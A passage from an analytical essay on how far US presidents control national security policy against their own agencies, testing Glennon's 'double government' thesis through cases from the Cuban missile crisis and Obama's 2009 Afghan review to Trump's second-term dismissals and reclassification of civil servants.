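4. Invade.
5. Bomb the missile sites.
6. Blockade the island.

Kennedy ruled out the first two at the start. Allison argued that he had no real choice, since a weak response would have cost him the confidence of Congress, his own officials and the voters. Krasner answered that a different president might have accepted those losses. The same disagreement arises over Glennon's "could not" and "would not". In Kennedy's case, Krasner's argument is stronger, because Kennedy still made the decision himself, even though his fear of looking weak explains it.

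The Air Force had more influence on the choice between bombing and a blockade. Kennedy's advisers wanted to know about a small strike on roughly 40 known missile sites. The Air Force had a plan for a much larger attack, meant to accompany an invasion, and spoke of about 500 sorties. It had also wrongly classified the missiles as mobile, so its commander would not promise that a small strike would destroy them all. Civilian experts found the error a week later, after Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

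Krasner doubts that a better estimate would have changed the decision. Robert Kennedy disliked the idea of an American Pearl Harbor, and the president could still bomb the missiles if the blockade failed. But Krasner concedes that a president in a crisis may have to accept options he could have improved with more time.

Krasner accepted that Allison was more convincing about how officials carry out policy than about how it is chosen. Kennedy ordered the Navy to move the blockade closer to Cuba to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, longer to think. Allison suspected that the ships stayed where they were, based on where a destroyer boarded a freighter. The Navy was also forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before Kennedy knew that it had found any.

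According to Krasner, agencies make their own policy only when the president is not paying attention, and what he pays attention to depends on his values. The first claim is plausible, but the second makes the argument too easy to defend. A president's time is limited, so any agency victory can be explained by saying he chose to spend his time on something else. A better test would be to examine cases in which a president clearly did pay attention and find out what he wanted, what his officials advised, who helped or blocked him, and what happened.

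### Obama's review of the Afghan war

In 2009 Obama gave the war in Afghanistan as much attention as anyone could reasonably expect. Star-Bulletin's *Inside the Situation Room* (2009) describes a three-month review with ten meetings of his national security team. Analysts wrote three dozen intelligence reports for him, and he spent nearly 11 hours on the war the day after Thanksgiving.

The commander in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal, wanted 40,000 more troops. CNAS (2011), a Washington think tank, reports that he and General David Petraeus had argued for as many as 80,000, while Vice President Joe Biden and other civilians preferred 20,000 and a narrower mission. The journalist Bob Woodward (2010) reports in *Military thwarted president seeking choice in Afghanistan* that Obama wanted options that would limit American involvement and provide a way out.

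Obama did not get the options he wanted. At the eighth meeting, on 11 November, he complained to his top military advisers, "You have given me one option." Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, protested that they had tried to offer a range. But everyone had agreed that two of the options were not feasible, and the other two were variations on 40,000 troops. Mullen later told Woodward, "I didn't see any other path."

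Obama spent two months asking the bureaucracy for alternatives without success. He eventually designed his own compromise and dictated a six-page document setting out its terms. His experience is hard to reconcile with Krasner's view that a president who devoted time to an issue could compel the bureaucracy to give him alternatives.

On 1 December 2009, Obama announced that he would send 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan and begin bringing troops home in July 2011. In *Remarks at the United States Military Academy at West Point, New York* (Obama, 2009), he rejected "a more dramatic and open-ended escalation" that could have committed the country to up to a decade of nation-building. The 30,000 troops were three-quarters of the number McChrystal wanted, and the generals had not asked for a date to begin the withdrawal.

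Accounts differ over who deserves credit for the withdrawal date. CNAS presents the whole package as a compromise put together by Gates, then defense secretary. Military Strategy Magazine says that Obama accepted Gates's option but insisted on a withdrawal timetable. The Nation's *Exit* also describes Obama as committed to a timetable throughout, though he seems to have satisfied Gates by making the pace depend on conditions in Afghanistan. Star-Bulletin supports Obama's part in the decision, reporting that at the November meeting he held up a chart of troop levels and told his advisers to move the curve to the left, so that the troops would arrive and leave sooner.

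The date soon became less definite. The Sunday after the speech, Gates, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and other officials said on television that any withdrawal beginning in July 2011 would be slow, according to a *New York Times* report reproduced by National Security Forum (2009). Obama had said in the speech itself that the withdrawal would depend on conditions, so the officials were not necessarily undoing his policy. The White House may have wanted to calm critics who thought he was giving up. CNAS reported in June 2011 that the first of the extra troops would leave that July, so Obama kept to the starting date.

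It is harder to say whether the military cornered Obama or persuaded him. Woodward's account suggests that it cornered him. In Star-Bulletin's account, based on dozens of interviews with participants, he began sceptical and became more willing to send troops as he learned more about what failure would mean. The two accounts are compatible, since Obama could have been convinced that the war needed more troops and still have resented being offered only one troop number. Many of those interviewed had an interest in presenting the review as careful, or themselves as independent.

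Kevin Marsh concludes in *Obama's Surge* (2014) that Allison's bargaining model describes the review accurately, because officials' jobs influenced what they recommended and they used political tactics to get it. Brookings notes that retired officers on the White House staff objected to McChrystal's request, which does not fit this pattern. Working for a president who doubted the plan may have influenced them more than their military careers did.

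The review is weaker evidence for Glennon than the quarrel suggests. Obama had not promised to leave Afghanistan. He approved an earlier request for troops soon after taking office, and that August he called the conflict a "war of necessity." The generals had also wanted more troops there for years and got them only when a president agreed. Obama told the cadets at West Point that commanders had repeatedly asked for reinforcements before he became president and had not received them. When he took office, about 32,000 Americans were serving in Afghanistan, compared with 160,000 in Iraq at the peak of that war.

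Bush sent more troops to Iraq in 2007 even though many senior officers doubted the plan, including the commander in Iraq, whom he replaced. In *A Tale of Two Surges*, Kelly McHugh (2015) compares how Bush and Obama tried to win over the public and silence critics in Congress, which both had to do regardless of what their generals thought. Both presidents sent more troops. If the military had opposed Obama's buildup as it opposed much of Bush's, Obama would have found a small force much easier to justify.

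### Guantánamo and the power of Congress

Obama's attention had less effect at Guantánamo. In January 2009, two days after taking office, he ordered the prison to close within a year. It was still open eight years later, even though Gates favoured closing it and Bush had too by the end of his presidency.

Most of the resistance to closing the Guantánamo prison came from Congress. In 2009 it refused Obama the money to do so, and it later barred him from spending anything to bring prisoners to the United States. Some detainees could not safely go home and no other country would take them, so Obama had nowhere to put them. He objected to the bans but signed the laws that contained them because those laws also funded the armed forces.

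Congress also required the defense secretary to certify that a prisoner was safe to transfer abroad, which gave the Pentagon a way to delay transfers. A secretary who signed took personal responsibility for anything the prisoner did later, and gained little if the prisoner caused no trouble. This incentive to delay fits Glennon's argument about blame well, although it came from a rule that Congress created.

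Obama did not close the prison at Guantánamo, but he reduced its population by more than four-fifths, from about 240 men when he took office to 41 when he left. Bush, who opened the prison, had already released more than 500, so most departures took place under him.

Voters who wanted the prison closed did not get their way, largely because voters elsewhere had elected people who wanted to keep it open. A president can therefore be too weak to keep a promise even when unelected officials are not the ones stopping him.

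### The openings to Cuba and Iran

In December 2014 Obama announced that the United States would restore diplomatic relations with Cuba after more than half a century. Two White House aides had negotiated in secret for about 18 months, and most of the government learned of the talks late. Embassies reopened the following summer.

The talks with Iran also began in secret, when a few American diplomats met Iranians in Oman. They led to an agreement in July 2015 in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* notes that the White House led both efforts. Keeping the groups small probably helped it do so. Secrecy usually helps the agencies against the president, according to Glennon, but in these cases it helped the president against opponents in his own government, in Congress and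 abroad.

A president needs few people for diplomacy of this kind. Obama did not have to ask thousands of soldiers or analysts to work differently to exchange ambassadors with Cuba. But he could not end the trade embargo, because Congress had put it into law.

Obama also could not make his changes to Cuba and Iran policy last. Trump restricted travel and business with Cuba in 2017 and left the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018, even though his defense secretary, James Mattis, had said that staying in it was in the country's interest. The agreement had lasted less than three years. In that time, two presidents got the opposite policies they wanted on Iran, which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that elections barely affect security policy. Porter could fairly reply that both presidents were trying to stop a hostile country from getting nuclear weapons and differed only over how.

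### Trump's orders to leave Syria

In December 2018 Trump abruptly ordered American troops out of Syria, where they were fighting the Islamic State alongside Kurdish forces. Mattis resigned over the order, as did Brett McGurk, the envoy to the international coalition against the Islamic State, according to Task & Purpose. Trump then agreed to leave about 200 troops. In October 2019 he again ordered troops out of the north-east of the country, as Turkey prepared to attack the Kurds, but soon decided that some should stay to guard oilfields.

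McGurk's successor, James Jeffrey, told Defense One (2020) as he was leaving his post that "we were always playing shell games" to avoid making clear "to our leadership" how many troops were there. He said the real number in the north-east was "a lot more than" the 200 or so that Trump had agreed to.

In this case, officials disliked a president's order and hid that they had not fully carried it out. No other case that Glennon or his critics cite comes as close to showing that officials kept a policy in place against a president's wishes. It is particularly good evidence because Jeffrey was describing his own conduct and did not need to admit to it.

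Deception explains only part of the result. Middle East Eye's *Outgoing US Syria envoy says he hid troop numbers from Trump* reports Jeffrey as saying that officials always persuaded Trump to keep a small force in Syria. If so, Trump had agreed to stay before anyone misled him about the number. Jeffrey also praised Trump's approach to the region, and may have believed he was serving the policy Trump would have chosen on reflection. It is dangerous for an official to believe this about a president who has already given an order.

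It is also unclear whom the officials deceived. Jeffrey spoke of "our leadership", and Defense One says his team misled senior leaders. Middle East Eye takes this to mean Trump. The defense secretary had his own reports from commanders and could presumably have learned the real number. A president who wanted to know could have demanded a weekly troop count, but he would have needed to suspect that the first number was wrong.

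The Syria case therefore partly supports both sides of the old dispute. Trump's advisers openly persuaded him to change his mind, as Krasner would expect of people a president has chosen to listen to. They then used their control over the details in a way that resembles Allison's account of the blockade of Cuba.

### Biden's departure from Afghanistan

As president, Biden inherited about 2,500 troops in Afghanistan and an agreement that Trump's administration had made with the Taliban to remove them by May 2021. In April he announced that all of them would leave. General Mark Milley, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, later told Congress they had believed that about 2,500 should stay.

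Biden got the complete withdrawal he wanted. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August, a bomb killed 13 American service members at the airport eleven days later, and the last troops left on 30 August. The war had gone on for almost 20 years and the top commanders wanted to continue it on a small scale, so this was about as hard a test of a president's control over security policy as a defender of Glennon could have chosen.

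Obama had the same legal power to withdraw from Afghanistan, but several things made the decision easier for Biden. Biden had opposed a large force since 2009 and knew the generals' arguments well. Trump had already reduced troop numbers and signed the agreement with the Taliban, so staying would probably have meant more fighting. Many voters were also tired of the war.

Withdrawing from Afghanistan hurt Biden politically, as his approval ratings fell during the chaotic evacuation and did not recover. A later president might conclude from this that he can overrule the military, or that he should not. The second lesson is consistent with Glennon's account of the political damage presidents risk. Biden's success in withdrawing fits less well with Glennon's stronger claim that presidents rarely prevail against united opposition, unless Glennon counts the politicians and diplomats who agreed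 with Biden as part of the network, which would mean the opposition was not united.

Biden's order was also easier to check than Trump's, because nobody could have hidden a garrison in Kabul after the Taliban had taken the city. Jeffrey could obscure the difference between 200 troops in Syria and several times that number, because both counted as a small force.

### Early changes in Trump's second term

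Trump changed policy on Ukraine much faster after he returned to office in January 2025. In early March he halted weapons deliveries and intelligence sharing, days after a public argument with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. He resumed both about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a ceasefire. The agencies had stopped this cooperation within days of his order, although they had spent three years building it.

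Aid is unusually easy to stop, because someone has to keep sending it. Trump also had more willing appointees than in his first term, so the episode is weak evidence of what he could have done with the officials he had in 2018.

That July the Pentagon held back some munitions from Ukraine. When reporters asked Trump who had ordered it, he said he did not know, and the shipments resumed. This looks like the autonomy that Glennon describes, except that the department interrupted an existing policy and the president restored it. Trump's own appointees ran the department, so permanent officials were not responsible for its departure from his wishes.

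Alliances changed less in those first months. Trump stayed in NATO, and in June 2025 its members agreed to aim to spend 5 per cent of their national income on defence and related security by 2035, after he had pressed them for years to spend more. This fits Porter's account, because the United States still led the alliance even as the spending expected of its members rose.

The same month, Trump bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, a step earlier presidents had considered but not taken. The military may have had worries, but officers have less reason to resist a strike they have planned for years than to resist the closure of their own programme.

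### Which cases get counted

A critic of Glennon could cite Cuba, the Iran agreement and the departure from Kabul, while a supporter could cite drone strikes, Syria and the 2009 review. Healy, in a review of Glennon published by the Cato Institute, counted four decisions about war under Obama and found them about evenly split, but adding one more would have changed the result. He notes that Glennon claims to predict "only tendency over time", namely that policy will change little between administrations. One counterexample cannot refute that prediction, but no one can say whether it has succeeded until "little" is defined.

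Open disputes between presidents and officials are the most visible cases, because journalists cover them and both sides give interviews, but they are also unusual. A programme that a president has never heard of produces no dispute to cover. For three decades, the NSA and its predecessors collected most of the telegraph traffic entering or leaving the United States under a programme called SHAMROCK, which took in 150,000 messages a month at its height. When it became public in the 1970s, the agency's longtime deputy director, Louis Tordella, did not know whether any president had ever been told about it. SHAMROCK may be the purest example of what Glennon means by double government, but a list of disputes between presidents and officials would leave it out.

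Lists of disputes also omit the changes that presidents wanted but never tried to make. Suppose a president wants to change 20 policies but expects to lose on 12 of them and never mentions those. He orders changes to the other eight and gets six. Counting only his orders gives a success rate of 75 per cent, although he got just 30 per cent of the changes he wanted.

Campaign promises help show whether presidents can get the security policy they want, because candidates make them before they know which fights they will lose. Political scientists who compare promises with later policy have generally found that elected governments carry out more than half of them, at least in part, which is more than many voters suppose. But these studies usually give small and large promises equal weight, and only a modest share of the promises concern security. They also count a promise as broken whether officials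 blocked the change, Congress blocked it, or the president changed his mind.

In the 1960s the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared how presidents' domestic and security proposals fared in Congress between 1948 and 1964. About 70 per cent of their proposals on defence and foreign policy succeeded, against about 40 per cent on domestic matters. Later researchers found that the gap shrank after Vietnam and depended on which party controlled Congress.

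Wildavsky's figures suggest that presidents have had at least as much freedom over security as over anything else. But Congress may have approved so many security proposals because the agencies wanted them too, so the figures do not settle whether Glennon is right. To find out, researchers would need to list the promises about security that presidents made as candidates, record what the agencies thought of each before the president acted, and compare how often presidents succeeded on the ones the agencies opposed with how often they succeeded on the rest. Doing the same for health or farming would show whether security agencies are any harder to overrule than other departments.

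### What presidents can and cannot move

Any pattern is tentative because there are so few cases and none were chosen at random, but the differences between the cases are large enough to be useful.

| Decision | What the president wanted | What officials advised | Who mainly blocked or helped him | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 2009 | A limited war with a way out | Mostly 40,000 more troops | Commanders offered few options, and Gates brokered a compromise | 30,000 more troops and a date to start leaving |
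| Guantánamo, from 2009 | To close the prison | Gates favoured closing it | Congress blocked the money and transfers | Prison open, with far fewer prisoners |
| Cuba and Iran, 2013–2015 | Diplomatic relations and a nuclear agreement | Few officials knew at first | A small group negotiated for him | He got both, but Trump reversed much of it |
| Syria, 2018–2019 | To bring the troops home | To keep a force there | Advisers persuaded him, and officials hid the numbers | Troops stayed |
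| Afghanistan, 2021 | To leave completely | Top commanders wanted about 2,500 troops to stay | An earlier agreement and public weariness helped | All troops left |

Presidents succeed most with decisions that they can announce, that few people have to carry out, and whose completion anyone can see. Examples include restoring relations with Cuba, leaving Kabul, and halting a weapons shipment. Officials can argue against such a decision or resign over it, but they can't easily pretend to have carried it out.

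Presidents have more trouble changing policy when the change needs a law or new money, as closing Guantánamo did. They also have more trouble controlling quantities, such as troop numbers. Obama could choose whether to send troops, but he depended on the military to tell him how many the mission needed. Trump depended on officials to tell him how many remained.

The cases only partly support the idea that presidents find it easier to expand military action than to reduce it. Bush's troop increase in Iraq and Trump's strikes on Iran fit this idea, but Biden's withdrawal from Afghanistan does not. The political damage Biden suffered afterwards may explain why so few presidents try to reduce military action.

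Programmes already under way are probably the hardest to change. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under Obama, compared the military's pressure for more targeted killings to a massive freight train. Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said that to stop it, "you would have to throw yourself on the tracks." Both men were political appointees. Obama had the authority to halt the strikes at any time, but agencies kept proposing new targets. He would have had to keep refusing them, knowing each time that he would get the blame if one of those people later carried out an attack.

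## Whether officials can resist a president, and what happens when they are removed

Officials who dislike a president's policy seldom refuse an order. They can ask for the order in writing, send it to the lawyers or carry it out slowly, and a busy president may not notice. These methods work only while the officials keep their jobs. Since January 2025 Donald Trump has replaced many of the people who ran the security agencies, which allows a test Glennon could not make in 2014. If those people were keeping old policies in place, those policies should have changed once they left, unless the incentives Glennon described soon made their replacements behave the same way.

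### How officials slow a president down

Harry Truman expected his successor, the retired general Dwight Eisenhower, to give orders from the Oval Office and find that "nothing will happen." The law professor Ingber quotes this remark in *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State* (2018). She defines resistance as any action or inaction inside the executive branch that hinders movement. Her definition covers both a lawyer who asks an awkward question in a meeting and an official who leaks a secret to stop a plan.

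According to Legal History Blog's *A History of Bureaucratic Resistance* (2016), another law professor, Jennifer Nou, compiled a narrower list of tactics, which civil servants have used in both good and bad faith. They can work slowly, build a written record, leak, enlist inspectors general and other allies, sue their own agency, or resign. Ingber adds refusing to act and asking members of Congress or their staff for help.

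Delay is often hard to distinguish from ordinary procedure. In July 2017 Trump announced on Twitter that transgender people could no longer serve in the armed forces. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Joseph Dunford, replied that nothing would change until the defense secretary had received the president's direction and issued guidance. Ingber thinks Dunford was following procedure, and she is probably right, because a personnel officer could not tell from a tweet what to do about people already serving. Trump signed a formal memorandum a month later.

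Officials can also influence a law before anyone votes on it. Glennon's June 2017 *Harper's* essay, "Security Breach", opens with a memory from his time as a Senate lawyer in the 1970s, which RealClearPolicy's *Trump's Tussle With the Bureaucratic State* (2017) reproduces. During an all-night negotiation over a bill on foreign aid and arms sales, he opened the wrong door while looking for coffee and found a State Department lawyer typing passages that House staff then presented as their own. Members of Congress could still have rejected the passages, but without knowing who had written them, they could not take the department's interest into account.

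A senior lawyer can object openly. In January 2017 Sally Yates, the acting attorney general, told the Justice Department not to defend Trump's ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. Trump dismissed her that night, and her replacement defended the ban. Leaks are harder for a president to reverse. The following month Michael Flynn lost his job as national security adviser after officials leaked that he had discussed sanctions with the Russian ambassador, which he had denied doing.

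Security clearances give officials some power over a president's appointments. The Daily Wire's *When the Deep State Came for Me* is a one-sided account by a Pentagon analyst whom Flynn wanted on the National Security Council staff. The analyst claims that the "Deep State" held the real power in 2017. Yet by his own account, his boss mentioned that he was under investigation but let him join the council staff after hearing that Flynn still wanted him. The Pentagon later suspended his clearance, which ended his work at the White House. Presidents can use clearances too, as Trump did when he revoked those of about 50 former intelligence officials on his first day back in office.

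Officials who resign in protest give up whatever influence they had. Miles Taylor, a political appointee at the Department of Homeland Security, instead stayed in his job and wrote anonymously in the *New York Times* in 2018 that he and others were working to frustrate parts of Trump's agenda. The op-ed gave Trump a reason to distrust even officials who were not resisting him. According to Fortune (2025), Trump signed a memorandum targeting Taylor in April 2025 and said Taylor was probably "guilty of treason". Taylor's lawyer replied that the memorandum did not identify any specific wrongdoing.

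### Telling friction from defiance

Ingber sorts resistance by its purpose as well as its method. The most common kind, which she calls neutral friction, slows any change regardless of its content. After an election, for example, Justice Department lawyers keep filing briefs based on the last administration's templates until someone tells them to stop. This may partly explain why Obama's Justice Department kept using Bush's state secrets arguments.

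Other officials resist because they think an order is illegal, because they see abuse, or because the evidence does not support a claim the White House wants to make. Some disagree with the policy. Ingber says that resistance to illegality and abuse is the most widely accepted kind. Resistance over policy is harder to justify, since voters chose the president's policy over the official's.

She argues that critics of the bureaucracy underestimate its formal authority. Congress gives many officials their duties by statute, so an official who follows the statute against a president's wishes is still obeying elected politicians. But she thinks both critics and admirers overestimate what officials can do in practice. Bosses can overrule them, other agencies can block them, and most of what they want to do needs somebody else's agreement.

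Sorting resistance by purpose is hard because only the official knows his purpose. A lawyer who hates a policy will look harder for legal problems with it, and may sincerely believe in the ones he finds. An easier test is whether the president could see the resistance and overrule it. He could do both with Yates's refusal and Dunford's delay, but not when James Jeffrey's team hid the number of troops in Syria.

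James Schlesinger's conduct in 1974 also fails this test. As defense secretary in the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, he reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House. Many people are glad he did, since Nixon was under great strain and controlled nuclear weapons. But Schlesinger was defying the president, and an official with worse judgement could justify defiance in the same way.

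Schlesinger, Yates, Taylor and Jeffrey all got their positions from a president or his appointees. Ingber says an appointee often has more in common with the career staff below her than with appointees in other agencies, because she works with that staff every day. Ingber also describes "ladder climbers" such as Yates, who rise from career jobs into political ones and know how to use the bureaucracy. A president who wants less resistance therefore has to choose his appointees carefully as well as control the career staff.

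Having more government lawyers does not always restrain a president more, because when they disagree he can choose the opinion that suits him, as critics said Obama did over Libya in 2011. Ingber adds that officials often defend the powers of the presidency over time, even while they slow down the current president. That behaviour would explain why a president has trouble changing a programme and why the legal claims behind it keep growing.

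Soldiers face a stricter version of the problem because they must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. Ghiotto (2025) argues that the military should be the final check on a president who orders it to kill a rival or seize the government, because a president's immunity from prosecution would not make such an order lawful. He adds that this check works only if the order is unlawful. An order to assassinate a rival clearly would be, but Maurer's *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (2025) describes the legal confusion that arises when a commander defies an apparently lawful order to use force at home. An officer who guesses wrong may face a court martial, so most will probably obey unless the order is obviously criminal.

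### Whether officials should be a check

Katyal (2006) made the best-known argument for relying on officials to restrain a president in *Internal Separation of Powers*, just after winning the Supreme Court case that applied part of the Geneva Conventions to the conflict with al Qaeda. He argued that Congress had largely stopped checking the president, so the executive branch needed checks of its own. He wanted agencies with overlapping duties to review each other's work, stronger job protection for civil servants, and an impartial official to settle disputes between agencies. His plan would let a president bypass these checks temporarily when the need was great.

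Elizabeth Magill, another law professor, asked in the title of her reply whether process can cure substance. The question is especially apt for security policy because, if Glennon is right that agencies disagree only on minor points, three agencies reviewing the same proposal will mostly reach the same answer.

In Jon Michaels's account, a president's agency heads, a protected civil service and ordinary citizens check each other inside the administrative state, much as the three branches do outside it. Take Care's *Let's Not Make a Constitutional Case Out of This* agrees that without some formal check, appointees are likely to push the president's agenda even when it is hard to reconcile with established law. However, Michaels's scheme loses the public's check in security policy, because citizens can comment on a proposed clean air rule but not on a covert operation they have never heard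 of.

Michaels (2018) also defends the bureaucracy against the charge that it is a deep state. He says Trump's supporters used the phrase as an all-purpose scapegoat to distract from corruption and incompetence in the White House. According to Jotwell, he prefers to speak of "bureaucratic depth", which he thinks a state needs in order to function.

Supporters of the unitary executive, the theory that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch, reject this kind of check. They argue that voters elect only the president and vice-president in that branch, and that if other officials can block the president, voters who dislike the result do not know whom to punish. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote that a president must be able to place "implicit faith" in his chief subordinates.

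Taft's argument is strongest for people such as the defense secretary, who exercise the president's judgement on his behalf, and weaker for the thousands of officials below them. As Civitas Institute notes, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Perkins* (1886) that Congress could restrict the removal of inferior officers whom department heads appoint.

Glennon objects to Katyal's kind of check for a different reason. He told the radio programme On the Media in 2017 that the intelligence, police and military agencies were the last ones anybody should trust to protect American liberty. In the 1960s and 1970s the FBI had tried to blackmail Martin Luther King, the Army had spied on civilians, and the NSA had carried out mass surveillance. If such agencies became a legitimate check on Trump, they could use the same power against a later president who wanted to reform them. Glennon called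 the likely result "a kind of bureaucratic dictatorship", though he thought some leaks about Trump were justified.

He also thought an open fight would weaken both sides. As another radio programme, This Is Hell!, summarised his *Harper's* argument, the CIA, FBI and NSA depend on the appearance of democratic control for their legitimacy. An agency that defeats a president in public destroys that appearance.

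Katyal and Glennon could both be right, because they have different officials in mind. It makes sense to protect the job of a Justice Department lawyer who can delay a case by refusing to sign a brief. It also makes sense not to rely on a surveillance agency to resist a president, because an agency that listens to telephone calls can ruin a politician's career.

Some of what people called resistance came from outside the government. RealClearPolicy's *Welcome to the Potemkin Village of Washington Power* (2019) accuses an "increasingly rogue" security establishment of taking power from elected institutions. Its example is an article by Admiral William McRaven, who thought Trump should leave office soon. But McRaven had retired, so he could only try to persuade people. In an exchange with Gentry about intelligence officers' "activism", David Barrett thought it more accurate to begin with Trump's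 hostility to the agencies and treat the officers' criticism as a response.

### Dickinson on a rogue president

In *Protecting the U.S. National Security State from a Rogue President*, published days before Trump returned to office, Dickinson (2025) argues that American institutions survived his first term "only just barely". She attributes their survival to officials who upheld the law and others who talked him out of breaking with long-standing practice. She quotes the congressional committee that investigated the Capitol attack, which credited officials, nearly all Republicans, who refused to help him overturn the election.

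She doubted this would work twice and wanted rules that officials could cite. She proposed limits on using troops at home under the Insurrection Act, on emergency powers, and on pardons for war crimes. She also wanted inspectors general to be better protected and judges to be more sceptical of the state secrets privilege.

She admits that a determined president could undo all of this, but she thinks each rule makes that harder. Her view of officials is more favourable than Glennon's, but her remedy might satisfy him too, because an official who refuses an order that a statute forbids is not making policy himself. However, several of her proposals needed new laws, which the president she was worried about could veto. Some needed the outgoing administration to act before January 2025, and the new president could withdraw those measures.

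### What a mismatched official costs

Most of the evidence about resistance consists of stories about famous people. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, instead measured whether officials do their jobs worse under a president from the other party. They took the personnel records of 2.9 million federal employees from 1997 to 2019 and matched about two-thirds of them to voter registration data.

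They then studied 15,187 officials who manage government contracts. They compared each official's contracts under different presidents, such as a Democrat's under Bush and then under Obama. The sample covered about 1.1 million contracts from 2004 to 2019. When an official and the president belonged to different parties, cost overruns rose by about 1 per cent of the contract's initial value, roughly 6 per cent more than the average overrun. A $10 million contract that would normally go about $1.7 million over budget would go about $1.8 million over.

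The effect appeared after both the Bush–Obama and the Obama–Trump transitions, mostly in large, complicated contracts, where the official's effort matters most. Complex contracts were also more likely to finish late. Low morale may be the cause, since federal employees surveyed reported working harder and believing more in their agency's mission when their own party held the White House. In an earlier version, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021) estimated the effect at 8 per cent of the average overrun, so its exact size is uncertain.

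This is good evidence that politics affects officials' work, but the effect is small, and it looks more like discouragement than sabotage. The evidence also doesn't cover the part of government that matters most for Glennon. The Defense Department's personnel data did not name its employees, so the researchers dropped all defence contracts, which made up more than a third of the service and construction contracts in their data.

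The same records show that elections barely change the party makeup of the career staff. Political appointees were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one, but they held only 0.24 per cent of the jobs. Career civil servants were about 0.2 points less likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president.

A 2020 study by Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis, cited by Spenkuch and colleagues, found higher turnover among the most senior civil servants in a new administration's first year, especially in departments whose staff tended to disagree with the president. But Spenkuch and colleagues found no partisan swing among senior career executives. The replacements seem to have had much the same mix of party loyalties as those who left. Until 2025, then, this turnover did not make senior career officials as a group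 noticeably more loyal to the new president.

### The dismissals since January 2025

Trump went much further in his second term. On 21 February 2025 he dismissed Charles Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. His defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the head of the Navy, the Air Force's second-ranking officer and the top military lawyers. Hegseth said he did not want the lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders.

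Dismissals at the intelligence agencies followed. In April Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, the director of the NSA. In May his Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, removed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies. The council had recently concluded that Venezuela's government probably did not control a gang called Tren de Aragua, contradicting Trump's justification for deporting people without normal hearings. In August Hegseth dismissed General Jeffrey Kruse, whose Defense Intelligence Agency had produced an early estimate that American bombing had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Trump also removed inspectors general and members of a privacy board.

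Two of these dismissals followed assessments that embarrassed the president. Gabbard's office said it was ending the politicisation of intelligence, and presidents are entitled to replace people they think are bad at their jobs. But whatever the real reason for the dismissals, other analysts could easily conclude that they would lose their own jobs over similar assessments.

In May 2025, after Secretary of State Marco Rubio took over as acting national security adviser, the White House put more than 100 National Security Council staff on leave in a single day. Many were on loan from other agencies and could return to them. Glennon counts the council's staff as part of the network, but the staff also help a president find out what the agencies are doing. A smaller staff may be more loyal, but it has less time to notice when the Pentagon has offered only one option.

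The most far-reaching change concerns job protection. On his first day back in office, Trump revived a 2020 plan to put career officials who influence policy in a new category, now called Schedule Policy/Career. Agencies could dismiss them without the usual procedures and appeals. The government's personnel office estimated that the category would cover about 50,000 jobs, 2 per cent of the civilian workforce and more than twelve times the number of political appointees. It issued the final rule in February 2026. The president still had to choose the jobs in a further order before anyone was reclassified, and unions went to court to stop the rule.

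The Supreme Court has mostly helped Trump remove people. In May 2025 it let him keep two dismissed members of independent labour boards out of office while their cases continued, and in July it let plans for large layoffs go ahead. Three days later the State Department laid off more than 1,300 people. In December 2025 the Court heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission that raised the question of whether Congress can protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal at all.

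These cases matter less for security policy than the attention they get suggests. A president could already dismiss the heads of the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA, and remove generals from their commands. The director of the CIA has had broad legal power to dismiss the agency's officers since 1947. Glennon's permanent officials kept their jobs largely because presidents chose not to remove them. Trump did not need a new law to start removing them, which is a serious problem for any theory that assumes a president cannot.

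### What changed and what stayed

Trump tried to ban transgender troops in both terms, which makes the ban a useful comparison. In his first term, 21 months passed between his tweets and the policy taking full effect. In his second, he signed an order in January 2025 and the Supreme Court let the Pentagon enforce it in May. Officials account for little of the difference. Dunford's insistence on a formal order delayed the ban by about a month in 2017, and most of the remaining delay came from lawsuits and the defense secretary's review of the policy.

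Trump's use of troops at home changed more clearly when his officials changed. In June 2020 his defense secretary, Mark Esper, publicly opposed using the Insurrection Act against protesters. Trump dismissed him that November. In June 2025 Trump used a different statute to send about 4,000 National Guard troops and 700 Marines to Los Angeles against the governor's wishes, and Hegseth supported him.

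In September 2025 the armed forces began killing people on boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. Previously, the Coast Guard would have tried to stop such boats and arrest the crews. More than 100 people had died by the end of the year. Admiral Alvin Holsey, who ran the command responsible for the strikes, announced in October that he would retire after less than a year in the job, reportedly after raising concerns. Removing the top military lawyers may have made the strikes easier to order, though nobody knows whether the former lawyers would have objected or whether Trump would have listened.

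Glennon could plausibly describe the boat strikes as continuity. For more than 20 years, presidents had claimed the power to kill suspected enemies without trial, and the military already had the aircraft and staff for such strikes and was used to carrying them out. But Trump was using that power against new targets, which fits Fraenkel's account better.

Liberal Currents' *Reconstructing the Executive Branch* lists unlawful dismissals and war with Iran among the signs that neither norms nor law can fully restrain Trump. The war is weaker evidence than the dismissals, since Obama also fought in Libya without authorization from Congress.

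The defence budget kept growing, and the administration asked Congress for about $1 trillion for 2026. It continued to replace the country's nuclear missiles, bombers and submarines, and it kept the prison at Guantánamo open. But Trump and the agencies both wanted all of this. Since the dismissals, there have been few clear cases in which he wanted to end a large programme and the agencies wanted to keep it.

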